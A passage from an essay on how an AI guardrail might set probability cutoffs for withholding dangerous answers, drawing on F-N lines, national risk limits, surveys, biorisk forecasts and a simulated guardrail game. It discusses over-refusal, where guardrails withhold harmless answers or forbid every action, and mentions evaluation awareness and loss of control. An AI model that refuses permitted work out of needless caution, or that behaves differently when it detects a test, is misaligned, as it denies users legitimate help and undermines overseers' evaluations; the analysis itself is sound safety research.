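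For everything the developer does not forbid, a safety margin has to cover the remaining error. Because the cutoff is so small, the developer should divide it by a safety factor rather than subtract a fixed amount. If the developer thinks the risk model could be wrong by a factor of 100, the cutoff becomes nine in ten trillion. The invented virus question, at one in a trillion, would then slightly exceed the cutoff. The AI would withhold the answer from the public-health laboratory because of doubts about the model, without any new evidence that the answer is dangerous.

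## Stricter cutoffs for larger disasters

A limit on each person's risk of death doesn't distinguish one huge disaster from many small ones with the same total deaths, so some regulators also limit how often an accident of a given size may happen. The permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises. An AI's designer could likewise lower the cutoff for withholding an answer as the possible death toll rises.

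### Frequency and death toll

These limits usually take the form of an F-N line. N is a number of deaths, and F is the permitted yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. The formula is:

F = C / Nᵏ

C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten, the formula gives a straight line with a slope of −k. With a slope of −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often, and with a slope of −2, a hundredth as often.

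At a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the line, as Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*. An accident that kills 100 people once every 100 years and one that kills 10,000 once every 10,000 years both average one death a year. A steeper slope adds disaster aversion, which means treating many deaths in one event as worse than the same number in separate events.

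The idea comes from nuclear power. In the 1960s, regulators judged a reactor by whether it could withstand a fixed list of accidents. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought this arbitrary. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the American Nuclear Society, Farmer proposed in 1967 that analysts assess the probability and consequences of a whole range of accidents. His curve showed the largest permitted release of radioactive iodine for an accident of a given probability.

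Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) showed that Farmer's curve, although it looks like an F-N line, is a probability density, which applies to accidents of each size separately, whereas an F-N line covers all accidents of at least a given size. If accidents that kill exactly N people happen C/N² times a year, accidents that kill N or more happen about C/N times a year. A density with a slope of −2 therefore corresponds to an F-N line with a slope of about −1, and may include no disaster aversion.

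### Two national limits at a million deaths

HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is greater than one in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on a political decision about one place, the chemical and fuel installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements.

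HSE published a single point, N = 50 and F = 1/5,000. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerned major chemical hazards and has since been withdrawn, drew a line through that point with a slope of −1, giving F = 0.01/N. The guidance put the boundary of the broadly acceptable band 100 times lower.

The Dutch guide value for hazardous sites is F = 0.001/N², which has a slope of −2. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007) found that national limits differed by a factor of more than 100 and considered the Dutch limit so restrictive that its merits were questionable. The table extends both lines to a million deaths.

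| Deaths (N or more) | HSE point extended at slope −1 | Dutch guide value, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a quadrillion |

At a million deaths, the Dutch limit is ten million times stricter than the British one. It is already ten times stricter at one death, and its steeper slope accounts for the remaining factor of a million.

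Neither limit was meant for disasters this large. Stanley and colleagues plot the HSE limit only up to 1,000 deaths. Both limits also apply to single sites. HSE counts all the chemical units one company controls in one location as one activity, and it counts a pipeline or a railway line the same way. An AI service used worldwide could count as one activity or as the equivalent of many. If a regulator treated it as equivalent to 100,000 sites, the permitted frequency would be 100,000 times higher than for a single site.

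If the whole service counts as one site, the cutoffs are too small to use. Dividing the extended HSE limit among the 90 million sensitive answers a year assumed earlier allows each answer to add about one in nine quadrillion to the probability of a million-death attack. The Dutch limit allows each answer to add about one in 90 sextillion (a 9 followed by 22 zeros).

Some existing risks would also be unacceptable under the extended lines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Gryphon Scientific that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. If such a pandemic killed at least a million people, even one every 13,000 years would be about 7,700 times the extended HSE limit. Other experts have strongly disputed the estimate, and it covers many laboratories,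 but neither point is likely to explain such a large gap. The gap could mean that society tolerates far too much risk from laboratories, or that a limit for one chemical site doesn't suit pandemics.

A designer can still use the slope without the starting height. The slope determines how much stricter the cutoff should be for a million deaths than for 1,000, and the cutoff for 1,000 can come from the cost formula or a yearly fatality limit.

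### Reasons for a steeper slope

One attack that kills a million people causes as many deaths as 1,000 attacks, spread over many years, that kill 1,000 people each. But after the first of the smaller attacks, developers can work out which answers helped and start withholding them, whereas they get no such warning before a single huge attack.

A large disaster can also destroy the means of coping with it. If a pandemic kills or disables enough doctors, farm workers and power engineers, more people die from hunger and untreated illness. A town hit by an explosion gets help from its neighbours, but in a worldwide disaster there may be nobody left to send it.

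This second argument supports a lower cutoff, but not necessarily a steeper slope. If social collapse would raise the death toll from one million to two million, the designer can use two million as N and keep the slope at −1. A designer who used the higher N and also chose a slope of −2 because of the collapse would count the same deaths twice.

HSE mentions the fear of irreversible harm to future generations as a concern for which there is no agreed weight. Human extinction is the extreme case, and no F-N line handles it well. Even at a slope of −2, the permitted frequency of an event that killed all eight billion people would be only about 2% lower than that of an event that killed 99% of them and left 80 million who might rebuild. The difference in harm becomes enormous if the people who would otherwise be born count as well. With 100 million births a year for a million years, extinction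 would prevent 100 trillion lives, or 12,500 times the number of people alive now. Whether those lives should count is disputed in ethics, and choosing a slope can't resolve that dispute.

HSE also believes society rejects some risks because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely. Applied literally to extinction, this view would mean a cutoff of zero. It is more practical to forbid the short list of answers described earlier and use numerical cutoffs for the rest.

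Companies have their own reason to be averse to disasters. Lewis imagines a company that thinks it could not survive if accidents killing ten or more people happened more than once in ten years, or if accidents killing 100 or more happened more than once in 300 years. The line through those two points has a slope of about −1.5. If the company has 30 sites and divides the limit equally, each site may have a ten-death accident only once in 300 years. But this reasoning is about protecting the company, which can go bankrupt only once. If an attack that killed 10,000 people would ruin an AI developer, the developer has no further financial reason to fear one that killed a million, although the public has good reason to fear the larger attack more.

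### The price of disaster aversion

A rule that gives extra weight to large disasters will sometimes lead to more deaths on average. Suppose a developer can withhold only one of two groups of answers. The first group would lead to one attack a year that kills ten people. The second would add a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, an average of one death a year. A rule with a slope of −2 weights each attack by the square of its death toll, so the first group scores 100 and the second scores a million. The developer would withhold the second group and accept nine more deaths in an average year. Supporters of disaster aversion may think that worthwhile, but they should state how many extra deaths they are accepting.

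HSE has been inconsistent on this point. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE reported that research had questioned giving explicit extra mathematical weight to accidents that kill many people, and it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that a judgement of gross disproportion should take account of large numbers of people "being killed in one go". Public concern also depends on more than the death toll. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low.

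### Two objections from decision theory

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that F-N lines give unreasonable and inconsistent results. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with two hazardous systems and the line F = 1/N. On average, one system has an accident that kills ten people every ten years, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people every 100 years. Each system reaches the line at one point, so each is just tolerable.

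Now suppose a regulator assesses the two together and doubles the limit to 2/N. Accidents that kill at least ten people happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, and accidents that kill at least 100 happen 0.01 times a year, against a limit of 0.02. The pair uses at most 55% of its limit, when it should again be just tolerable. An AI developer with two products could gain room for extra risk in the same way, by having them assessed as one.

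The inconsistency arises because the test depends only on the point where a system's risk is highest relative to the line. For the same reason, a site can also fail even though it averages fewer deaths than one that passes. Under the extended HSE line, a site fails if its only possible accident would kill 1,000 people and has a yearly probability of 1.1 in 100,000, which averages 0.011 deaths a year. Another site could stay just below the line at every accident size from one death to 1,000 and pass, although it would average nearly seven times as many deaths.

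Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, which is the average harm when each outcome is weighted by how bad it is. The weight can rise faster than the number of deaths, so a designer who accepts their objection can still be averse to disasters but has to give up the pass-or-fail comparison with a line.

The other objection concerns fairness. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that preferring to share risk equally conflicts with being averse to catastrophes. Suppose a dangerous task can be arranged so that one person faces certain death and another is safe, or so that each faces an independent 50% chance of death. Both options have one expected death. The second is fairer, but it has a 25% chance of killing both people. Preferring it means treating two deaths as less than twice as bad as one, while disaster aversion means treating them as more than twice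 as bad.

One reply is that the conflict depends on what fairness means. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness in the process that exposes people to risk from fairness in who dies. If the two people drew lots to decide which of them dies, each would have a 50% chance of dying, and only one would die. Someone who also wants them to share a fate would still prefer the independent risks.

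The example also assumes that one person's death doesn't affect the other's chances, which is wrong for a contagious virus. A pandemic can expose everyone to a similar risk and still kill millions at once, so reducing its probability makes a catastrophe less likely without distributing risk less fairly. Keeney's conflict matters more when a guardrail protects against large disasters but allows more small attacks in exchange, especially if those attacks mostly harm one group.

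### A table of cutoffs

A designer can turn a slope into a rule by sorting harm events into severity bands and giving each band a cutoff. Stanley and colleagues do this for accident scenarios at chemical plants. For existing plants, they allow a scenario that kills one person a frequency of up to 1 in 10,000 per year, and a scenario that kills ten people up to 1 in 100,000 per year. Their targets for new plants are ten times stricter. They suggest that each band cover a tenfold range of death tolls and that the target for the largest toll apply to the whole band.

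The next table applies the same method to single answers. It starts with a cutoff of one in ten million for events that kill up to 1,000 people, close to the one in 11 million derived earlier from a yearly fatality limit. The top band extends to eight billion deaths, the world's population.

| Deaths in the harm event | Cutoff at slope −1 | Cutoff at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
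| 1,001 to 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| 100,001 to 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1,000,001 to 10 million | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a quadrillion |
| More than 10 million | 1 in 80 trillion | 1 in 640 quintillion |

The invented virus answer added one in a trillion to the probability of a million-death attack. The guardrail allows this answer at a slope of −1 but withholds it at a slope of −2. Whether the public-health laboratory gets the answer therefore depends on a choice about disaster aversion that its staff would never see.

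Bands are easy to read, but the cutoff jumps at their edges. If the estimated death toll rises from 990,000 to 1.1 million, the cutoff becomes ten times stricter at a slope of −1 and 100 times stricter at −2. A guardrail could avoid these jumps by calculating a cutoff from each estimated death toll, but a short published table would make the policy easier for outsiders to dispute.

The log-odds rule in the 2026 Scientist AI paper already sets different limits for different disasters, because the added probability it permits depends on the background risk. Suppose the background risk is 1% a year for an attack that would kill 1,000 people and 0.01% a year for one that would kill a million. With the same α for both, the rule permits about 100 times less added probability for the larger attack. But that attack would kill 1,000 times as many people, so the rule permits about ten times as many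 added expected deaths from it. To avoid this, the designer would have to set a stricter α for larger disasters.

### Answers that could lead to several outcomes

One answer can contribute to a small attack, a large one or both. The simplest rule is to check each band separately and withhold the answer if the estimate for any band reaches that band's cutoff. Under this rule, an answer could fall just below the cutoff in all six bands and still pass, with almost six times the harm that one band allows. Dividing the bands more finely would let even more harm through.

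It is better to add the bands together. For each one, the guardrail divides the added harm probability, p, by the cutoff, c, and it withholds the answer if the total is at least 1:

p₁/c₁ + p₂/c₂ + … + p₆/c₆ ≥ 1

Suppose an answer adds six in 100 million to the probability of an attack that kills up to 1,000 people, and six in 100 billion to the probability of one that kills between 100,001 and a million. At a slope of −1, each figure is 60% of its cutoff. The answer passes each check separately, but the two percentages add up to 120%, so the guardrail withholds it. The death-toll bands must not overlap. If one covered "at least 1,000 deaths" and another "at least 100,000", the guardrail would count any attack in the second band twice.

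This sum is a form of the expected disutility that Evans and Verlander recommend, and it avoids the inconsistency of F-N lines. If two answers each have a total of exactly 1, their combined total is 2, provided the increases in probability from the two answers add together.

The sum can also include benefits. If an answer makes some disasters less likely, those bands contribute negative amounts. Disaster aversion then gives more weight to the answer's benefits as well as its risks. With a slope of −2, preventing a natural pandemic that would kill a million people counts as much as preventing a million attacks that would each kill 1,000. The designer would need to limit how far unverified benefits can offset a risk.

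A steep slope makes the total depend heavily on the worst outcomes, which are also the hardest to estimate. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that an attack would kill a million people instead of 1,000 made the cutoff about 100 times stricter. If the guardrail weights outcomes by the square of the death toll, the cutoff has to be about 100,000 times stricter, and nearly all of that increase comes from the 10% estimate. If the true chance were 1%, this cutoff would be about ten times too strict. A designer with poor estimates of the largest disasters therefore has good reason to start with a slope of −1, include indirect deaths in N, and require a separate argument for anything steeper.

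### Severity in proposals for AI

Proposals for AI already use severity scales, but they generally don't set an acceptable probability for each level. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend scales that divide possible harms into bands, such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. They want developers and regulators to identify intolerable risks by combining the severity of each outcome with its likelihood. However, they give no acceptable probability for any band, and they decline to recommend standard severity scales or definitive estimates of likelihood.

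Raman and colleagues describe two existing tools that could supply part of such a rule. A framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, generally grades harm from AI on a logarithmic scale, as an F-N graph does. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI, using a matrix that combines severity and likelihood into a risk level. Raman and colleagues consider both approaches promising but don't think either is ready to be used on its own. They warn that relying only on probabilistic assessment could draw attention away from dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

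Most of the numerical limits they do propose are on what a model can do. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would call a model's risk intolerable if it raised an attacker's chance of success at any relevant stage by at least 25 percentage points. Another test is whether the model gets a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance. For deception, they tentatively suggest that a model should be able to tell correctly whether it is in a test or in real use no more than 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

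The 25-point limit is the same whether the attack would kill 100 people or a million. Suppose one group a year attempts a million-death attack, and a model raises its overall chance of success by 24 points. The model would stay below the limit yet add an expected 0.24 successful attacks, or 240,000 deaths, a year. Raman and colleagues intend their limits to be conservative, and a model that helps with one stage may add far less to the chance of completing the whole attack. They also say an ideal version would include explicit risk tolerances and likelihood estimates.

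## Surveys and forecasts: the risk people accept and the risk experts expect

A designer could base an explicit risk tolerance on how much risk the public accepts. Researchers have tried to measure this, first from people's behaviour and later by asking them. To check whether a tolerance is being met, the designer also needs to know how likely AI-enabled disasters are, and researchers have asked experts and skilled forecasters to estimate this.

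### Accepted risks in behaviour and in surveys

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who later proposed risk limits for nuclear power, pioneered the first approach in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so he could infer what people tolerate from accident statistics. For each activity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the economic benefit. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with an electricity supply. Accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

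The victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have chosen the risk, so Starr's ratio supports a much stricter cutoff than a comparison with skiing would. HSE uses a smaller ratio. Its upper limit for workers, who have some choice about their jobs, is ten times its limit for the public.

People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it, so their behaviour is weak evidence that they consent to it. A family living beside a chemical plant may be unable to afford to move. A developer who applied Starr's method to AI could treat the popularity of chatbots as acceptance of a pandemic risk that most users have never considered.

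In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. They accepted more risk where they saw more benefit. They also rated nine characteristics of each risk, including whether people choose it, control it and understand it. These ratings helped predict how much risk they would accept for a given benefit.

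Later surveys of this kind grouped the characteristics into two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. An engineered pandemic would score high on both, so this research predicts that people will tolerate very little risk of one. The research doesn't give a number for the cutoff, and a group of 76 civic volunteers could not represent the public.

Asking a larger group would not solve the problem, because most people have little feel for tiny probabilities. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) note in *Beyond the Triplet* that people's sense of risk seems fairly insensitive to the actual probability of harm. Someone might give the same answer about a one-in-ten-million risk as about a one-in-ten-billion risk, but a guardrail with the second cutoff is 1,000 times stricter. Troxell and colleagues also observe that calling something a risk implies that people are willing to accept it, when they may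 not be. A survey that asks how much risk is acceptable can lead people who would accept none to name a figure.

### Do people want extra protection against large disasters?

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff questioned the disaster aversion built into steep F-N lines. They argued that no formula based only on the number of deaths can predict how society will react, because people also respond to what an accident leads them to expect in the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm because railways are familiar, while a small accident in a new and poorly understood technology may cause much more if people take it as a warning of worse to come.

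By this reasoning, an AI-assisted attack that killed five people could alarm the public more than a coach crash that killed 50. Part of that reaction would be sensible, since the attack would be evidence that the guardrail's estimates were too low. A designer can't represent this with a steeper slope, because that would give the smaller event less weight. A better approach would be to plan to recheck the estimates after any attack, however few people it killed.

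Other researchers have asked people to trade large accidents against small ones. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) studied safety on the London Underground and found that people placed essentially no extra value on preventing deaths in large accidents. But people valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the roads, for reasons such as passengers' lack of control. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) asked people about similar trade-offs involving natural hazards and also found evidence against disaster aversion.

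Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found a different result in choice experiments in Japan about deaths from electricity generation. People were willing to pay more to prevent deaths in a nuclear disaster than routine deaths from fossil fuels. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because a nuclear disaster is larger, more dreaded and less familiar than air pollution. If dread explains the difference, a designer who wants to follow public preferences has a reason to lower the cutoff for engineered pandemics in general, but not further for each extra death.

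We can learn little from this research about the largest harm events. Train crashes and avalanches rarely kill more than a few hundred people. People who consider 100 deaths 100 times as bad as one death might still consider a million deaths far more than 1,000 times as bad as 1,000 deaths, because society could collapse as a result.

### Surveys of acceptable risk from AI

In two recent surveys, people weighed a probability of an AI catastrophe against benefits or delays. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 security specialists, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The researchers asked them how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The related forecasting question defined a catastrophe as an event caused by AI that killed more than 10 million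 people before 2050.

The largest group of respondents, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

We can convert these survey responses into cutoffs using the earlier assumption of 90 million sensitive answers a year. Over 24 years, a 1% limit allows each answer to add about one in 220 billion to the probability of a catastrophe, and a 20% limit allows one in 11 billion. The earlier table's cutoff for events that kill between one and ten million people, one in 100 billion, lies between these two figures. But the respondents were setting a limit for every kind of AI catastrophe, including loss of control over AI, so the cutoff for misuse would have to be stricter.

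Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also compared each person's limit with their forecast. Only 56 people gave a figure for both. They report that 61% of these people (about 34) put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. That includes the 16% whose forecast and limit fell in the same range. Someone who chose 1–5% for both might expect a 2% risk and accept a 4% one. For 45% (about 25 people), the forecast was clearly above the limit.

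The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and warn that the sample may overrepresent people already worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the survey. Even a perfectly representative sample of US officials could not show that the risk is justified, because they were weighing it against AI leadership, and a catastrophe could kill people in countries that gain nothing from that leadership.

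Probabilities are also easy to misreport. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33% is the median probability respondents gave to this outcome, not the share who expected it.

In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Noetel puts aviation's toll at about 150 deaths a year. If a designer accepted the same number of deaths from AI misuse, the cutoff for the million-death event would be about one in 600 billion, 53 times stricter than the one derived from HSE's one-in-a-million limit. The hypothetical virus answer, at one in a trillion, would still be below this cutoff.

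It is doubtful that the respondents had such a figure in mind. Most people know that flying is safe, and few know the death rate, so the answer may mean little more than "very safe". Nor does agreeing with a standard cost anything. Other questions in the survey did attach a cost:

- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.
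- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

The second result comes closest to measuring public tolerance, but it gives only an upper limit for half the sample, since someone who rejects a 1% risk might accept 0.1% or none at all. The first result doesn't show that people find a 0.5% risk acceptable, because respondents were comparing it with something worse.

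Noetel's headline figure, based on forecasts of AI catastrophe, is an expected death toll 4,000 times that of aviation, which Noetel likens to five airliners crashing every day. The figure averages a small chance of an enormous disaster over many years. The comparison may help readers grasp the expected death toll, but people who would refuse to fly if five airliners crashed every day might feel differently about a small chance of one disaster.

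In both surveys, these questions are about AI development as a whole. Someone who would wait ten years for safer AI has not said how many harmless questions a guardrail may refuse in order to stop one attack. To find out, researchers could show people requests like the one from the public-health laboratory and ask which errors they would rather the guardrail made. Companies don't appear to be collecting this information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, found no evidence that one developer had asked the public what risk it finds acceptable.

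Most polls about AI measure worry or support for regulation, and a designer can't derive a cutoff from either. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that most of 2,000 US adults opposed developing human-level AI until someone proves it safe and controllable. Taken literally, that standard requires zero risk, but few respondents are likely to have considered what it would rule out.

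Worry can also be widespread without being strong. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled in 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. People who believed AI would probably kill everyone might be expected to rank it higher, so some of the 27% may not have meant "likely" as a statement about probability. In message tests with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and warnings about extinction had the least.

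### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Public surveys can inform the choice of a tolerance, but estimating the size of the danger is a task for forecasters. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants first gave an unconditional estimate, then estimates that assumed AI had reached certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study, and the table gives the median expert's answers from its summary, along with the rise in log-odds they imply.

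| Assumption | Probability in 2028 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | – |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1.62 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 1.44 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.29 |

The safeguards include measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. A guardrail's designer can't take credit for the whole drop from 1.25% to 0.4%, because part of it depends on that screening.

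The last column is comparable to A_safe, the 2026 Scientist AI limit on a whole deployment. If the forecasts were right and the only effect of AI were the one in the table, a deployment with these safeguards would need an A_safe above 0.29. However, the baseline already includes whatever help the experts expected AI to give by 2028, so the true increase is probably larger. The forecasts are also conditional, and an expert might think a world with such capable AI would differ in other ways that affect the risk of an epidemic.

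The number of deaths matters as much as the probability. Without safeguards, the influenza scenario adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic, or 950 expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people. That is well below the 8,000 deaths a year that HSE's broadly acceptable risk would allow worldwide. But the definition of the harm event sets no upper limit on deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately models attacks by lone individuals, where AI might raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. It equates this increase with 12,000 added deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At that death toll, the 0.95-point increase would cause about 13,000 expected deaths a year, more than the 8,000 allowed.

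### How the forecasts have held up

One of the study's assumptions was that AI would match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. This suggests that the 1.5% figure was more relevant than the 0.3% baseline, but only if an AI that does well on a written test also helps people to make pathogens.

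In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices with only internet access to complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those who could also use AI. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

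Virologists made the worst predictions. The median virologist expected 40% of the AI group to succeed, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate forecasts) expected 16%. The groups were small, with only 17 virologists, but the result is a reason not to rely on subject experts alone when estimating the steps in a risk model.

Before the trial results came out, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold spread. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

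The range of answers also narrowed. Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial results and seeing other people's forecasts brought the group closer together. The forecasters may have learned something, or some of them may have moved towards the majority. The estimate also includes accidental leaks from laboratories, so a guardrail could not use it directly as the background risk of deliberate attacks.

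The trial tested models from the summer of 2025, and current models are much more capable. The forecasters expected success with AI to rise only slowly, to 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A developer could therefore use new trials to update the estimate before any attack happens, although the size of the update would depend on the forecasters' judgement.

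### Forecasts of larger catastrophes

Forecasters disagree more about extreme events. The forum post *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports forecasts from an earlier tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% probability of extinction caused by an engineered pathogen and the median biorisk expert gave 1%. Compared with the superforecasters, the experts expected more bioweapon attacks that kill at least 1,000 people but fewer that kill at least 100,000. Designers who relied on different groups could therefore disagree about which severity band needed the most protection.

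The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 5% if it is rapid.

A 5% chance of 800 million deaths is 40 million expected deaths, or about 1.6 million a year until 2050. Each person's yearly risk of death, averaged over eight billion people, would be about one in 5,000, twice HSE's upper limit for the public. With slow progress, it would be about one in 25,000, which is within HSE's tolerable band. These figures cover every way AI might cause a catastrophe, and withholding answers can reduce only the part that comes from misuse.

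Some expert surveys give much higher probabilities because they define catastrophe more loosely. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. At $14.2 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, so a designer can't tell which cutoff to compare these probabilities with.

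Adding up the 18 probabilities would also be wrong. MIT Sloan notes that the categories overlap and the risks may interact, so one pandemic might count under several headings. Even with practical safety measures in place, the experts gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. They did not estimate how much of the remaining risk a stricter guardrail could remove, which a designer would need to know before accepting more false refusals.

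## Controlled tests of missed hazards and false refusals

Researchers can measure missed hazards and false refusals directly by using cases already known to be dangerous or harmless. In one experiment with a simulated game, Bengio and colleagues varied a cutoff on the probability of harm. Most tests of real language models are less direct. Researchers write hazardous and harmless prompts and count how many of each the model answers.

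### The exploding bandit

The game is a version of the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An AI agent has ten levers and up to 25 turns. Each lever has some of ten possible features. A lever's average payout is the number of its features that are on a single hidden list, and actual payouts vary randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates its beliefs after each payout.

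If a payout is above a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends, which counts as a death. This makes the most profitable levers the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues designed the game this way to imitate situations where profit conflicts with safety.

On each turn, a guardrail estimates how likely each lever is to cause an explosion and forbids any lever whose estimate is above the cutoff. If it forbids all ten, the game ends. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 games:

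- The first knew the hidden list, which no real system could, so it showed how well a cutoff works with perfect knowledge.
- The second averaged the estimates from all the lists, weighted by plausibility.
- The third used the highest estimate from any sufficiently plausible list, with β setting how plausible a list had to be.
- The fourth used the list with the highest product of plausibility and harm probability.

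With a low enough cutoff, there were almost no deaths under the guardrail with access to the list and none under the averaging guardrail. With a cutoff of 10%, there were many deaths even under the guardrail with perfect knowledge. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns dies in about 93% of games (1 − 0.9²⁵). The guardrail worked correctly, because each action was within the cutoff. To keep the risk for a whole game to 10%, the cutoff would have to be about 0.4% per turn.

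The agent earned more by taking more risk, up to a point. With a 10% cutoff and β close to 1, rewards began to fall because the agent died early in so many games. It also generally earned less with the averaging guardrail, which did not have the list, than with the guardrail that did.

When β was close to 0, the third guardrail rejected almost everything, even with a looser cutoff, so the agent rarely died but earned little. On the first turn, every list is equally plausible, and a very small β keeps them all. By a rough calculation from the game's settings, the machine explodes at a payout of about four. Averaged over all the lists, a lever with five features has about a 15% chance of causing an explosion. But under the lists on which all five features pay, the chance is about 80%. The guardrail uses this higher figure, so it may forbid all ten levers before the agent has learned anything.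 A guardrail for answers has a similar problem, because withholding an answer gives it no evidence about what the user would have done.

Bengio and colleagues also found that with larger values of β, the third guardrail's estimates were too high more often than the theory guarantees. These overestimates came from safer levers. For levers with a true harm probability of 50%, a large β usually made the estimate too low. A guardrail can therefore be too cautious about most actions and still underestimate the risk of the most dangerous ones.

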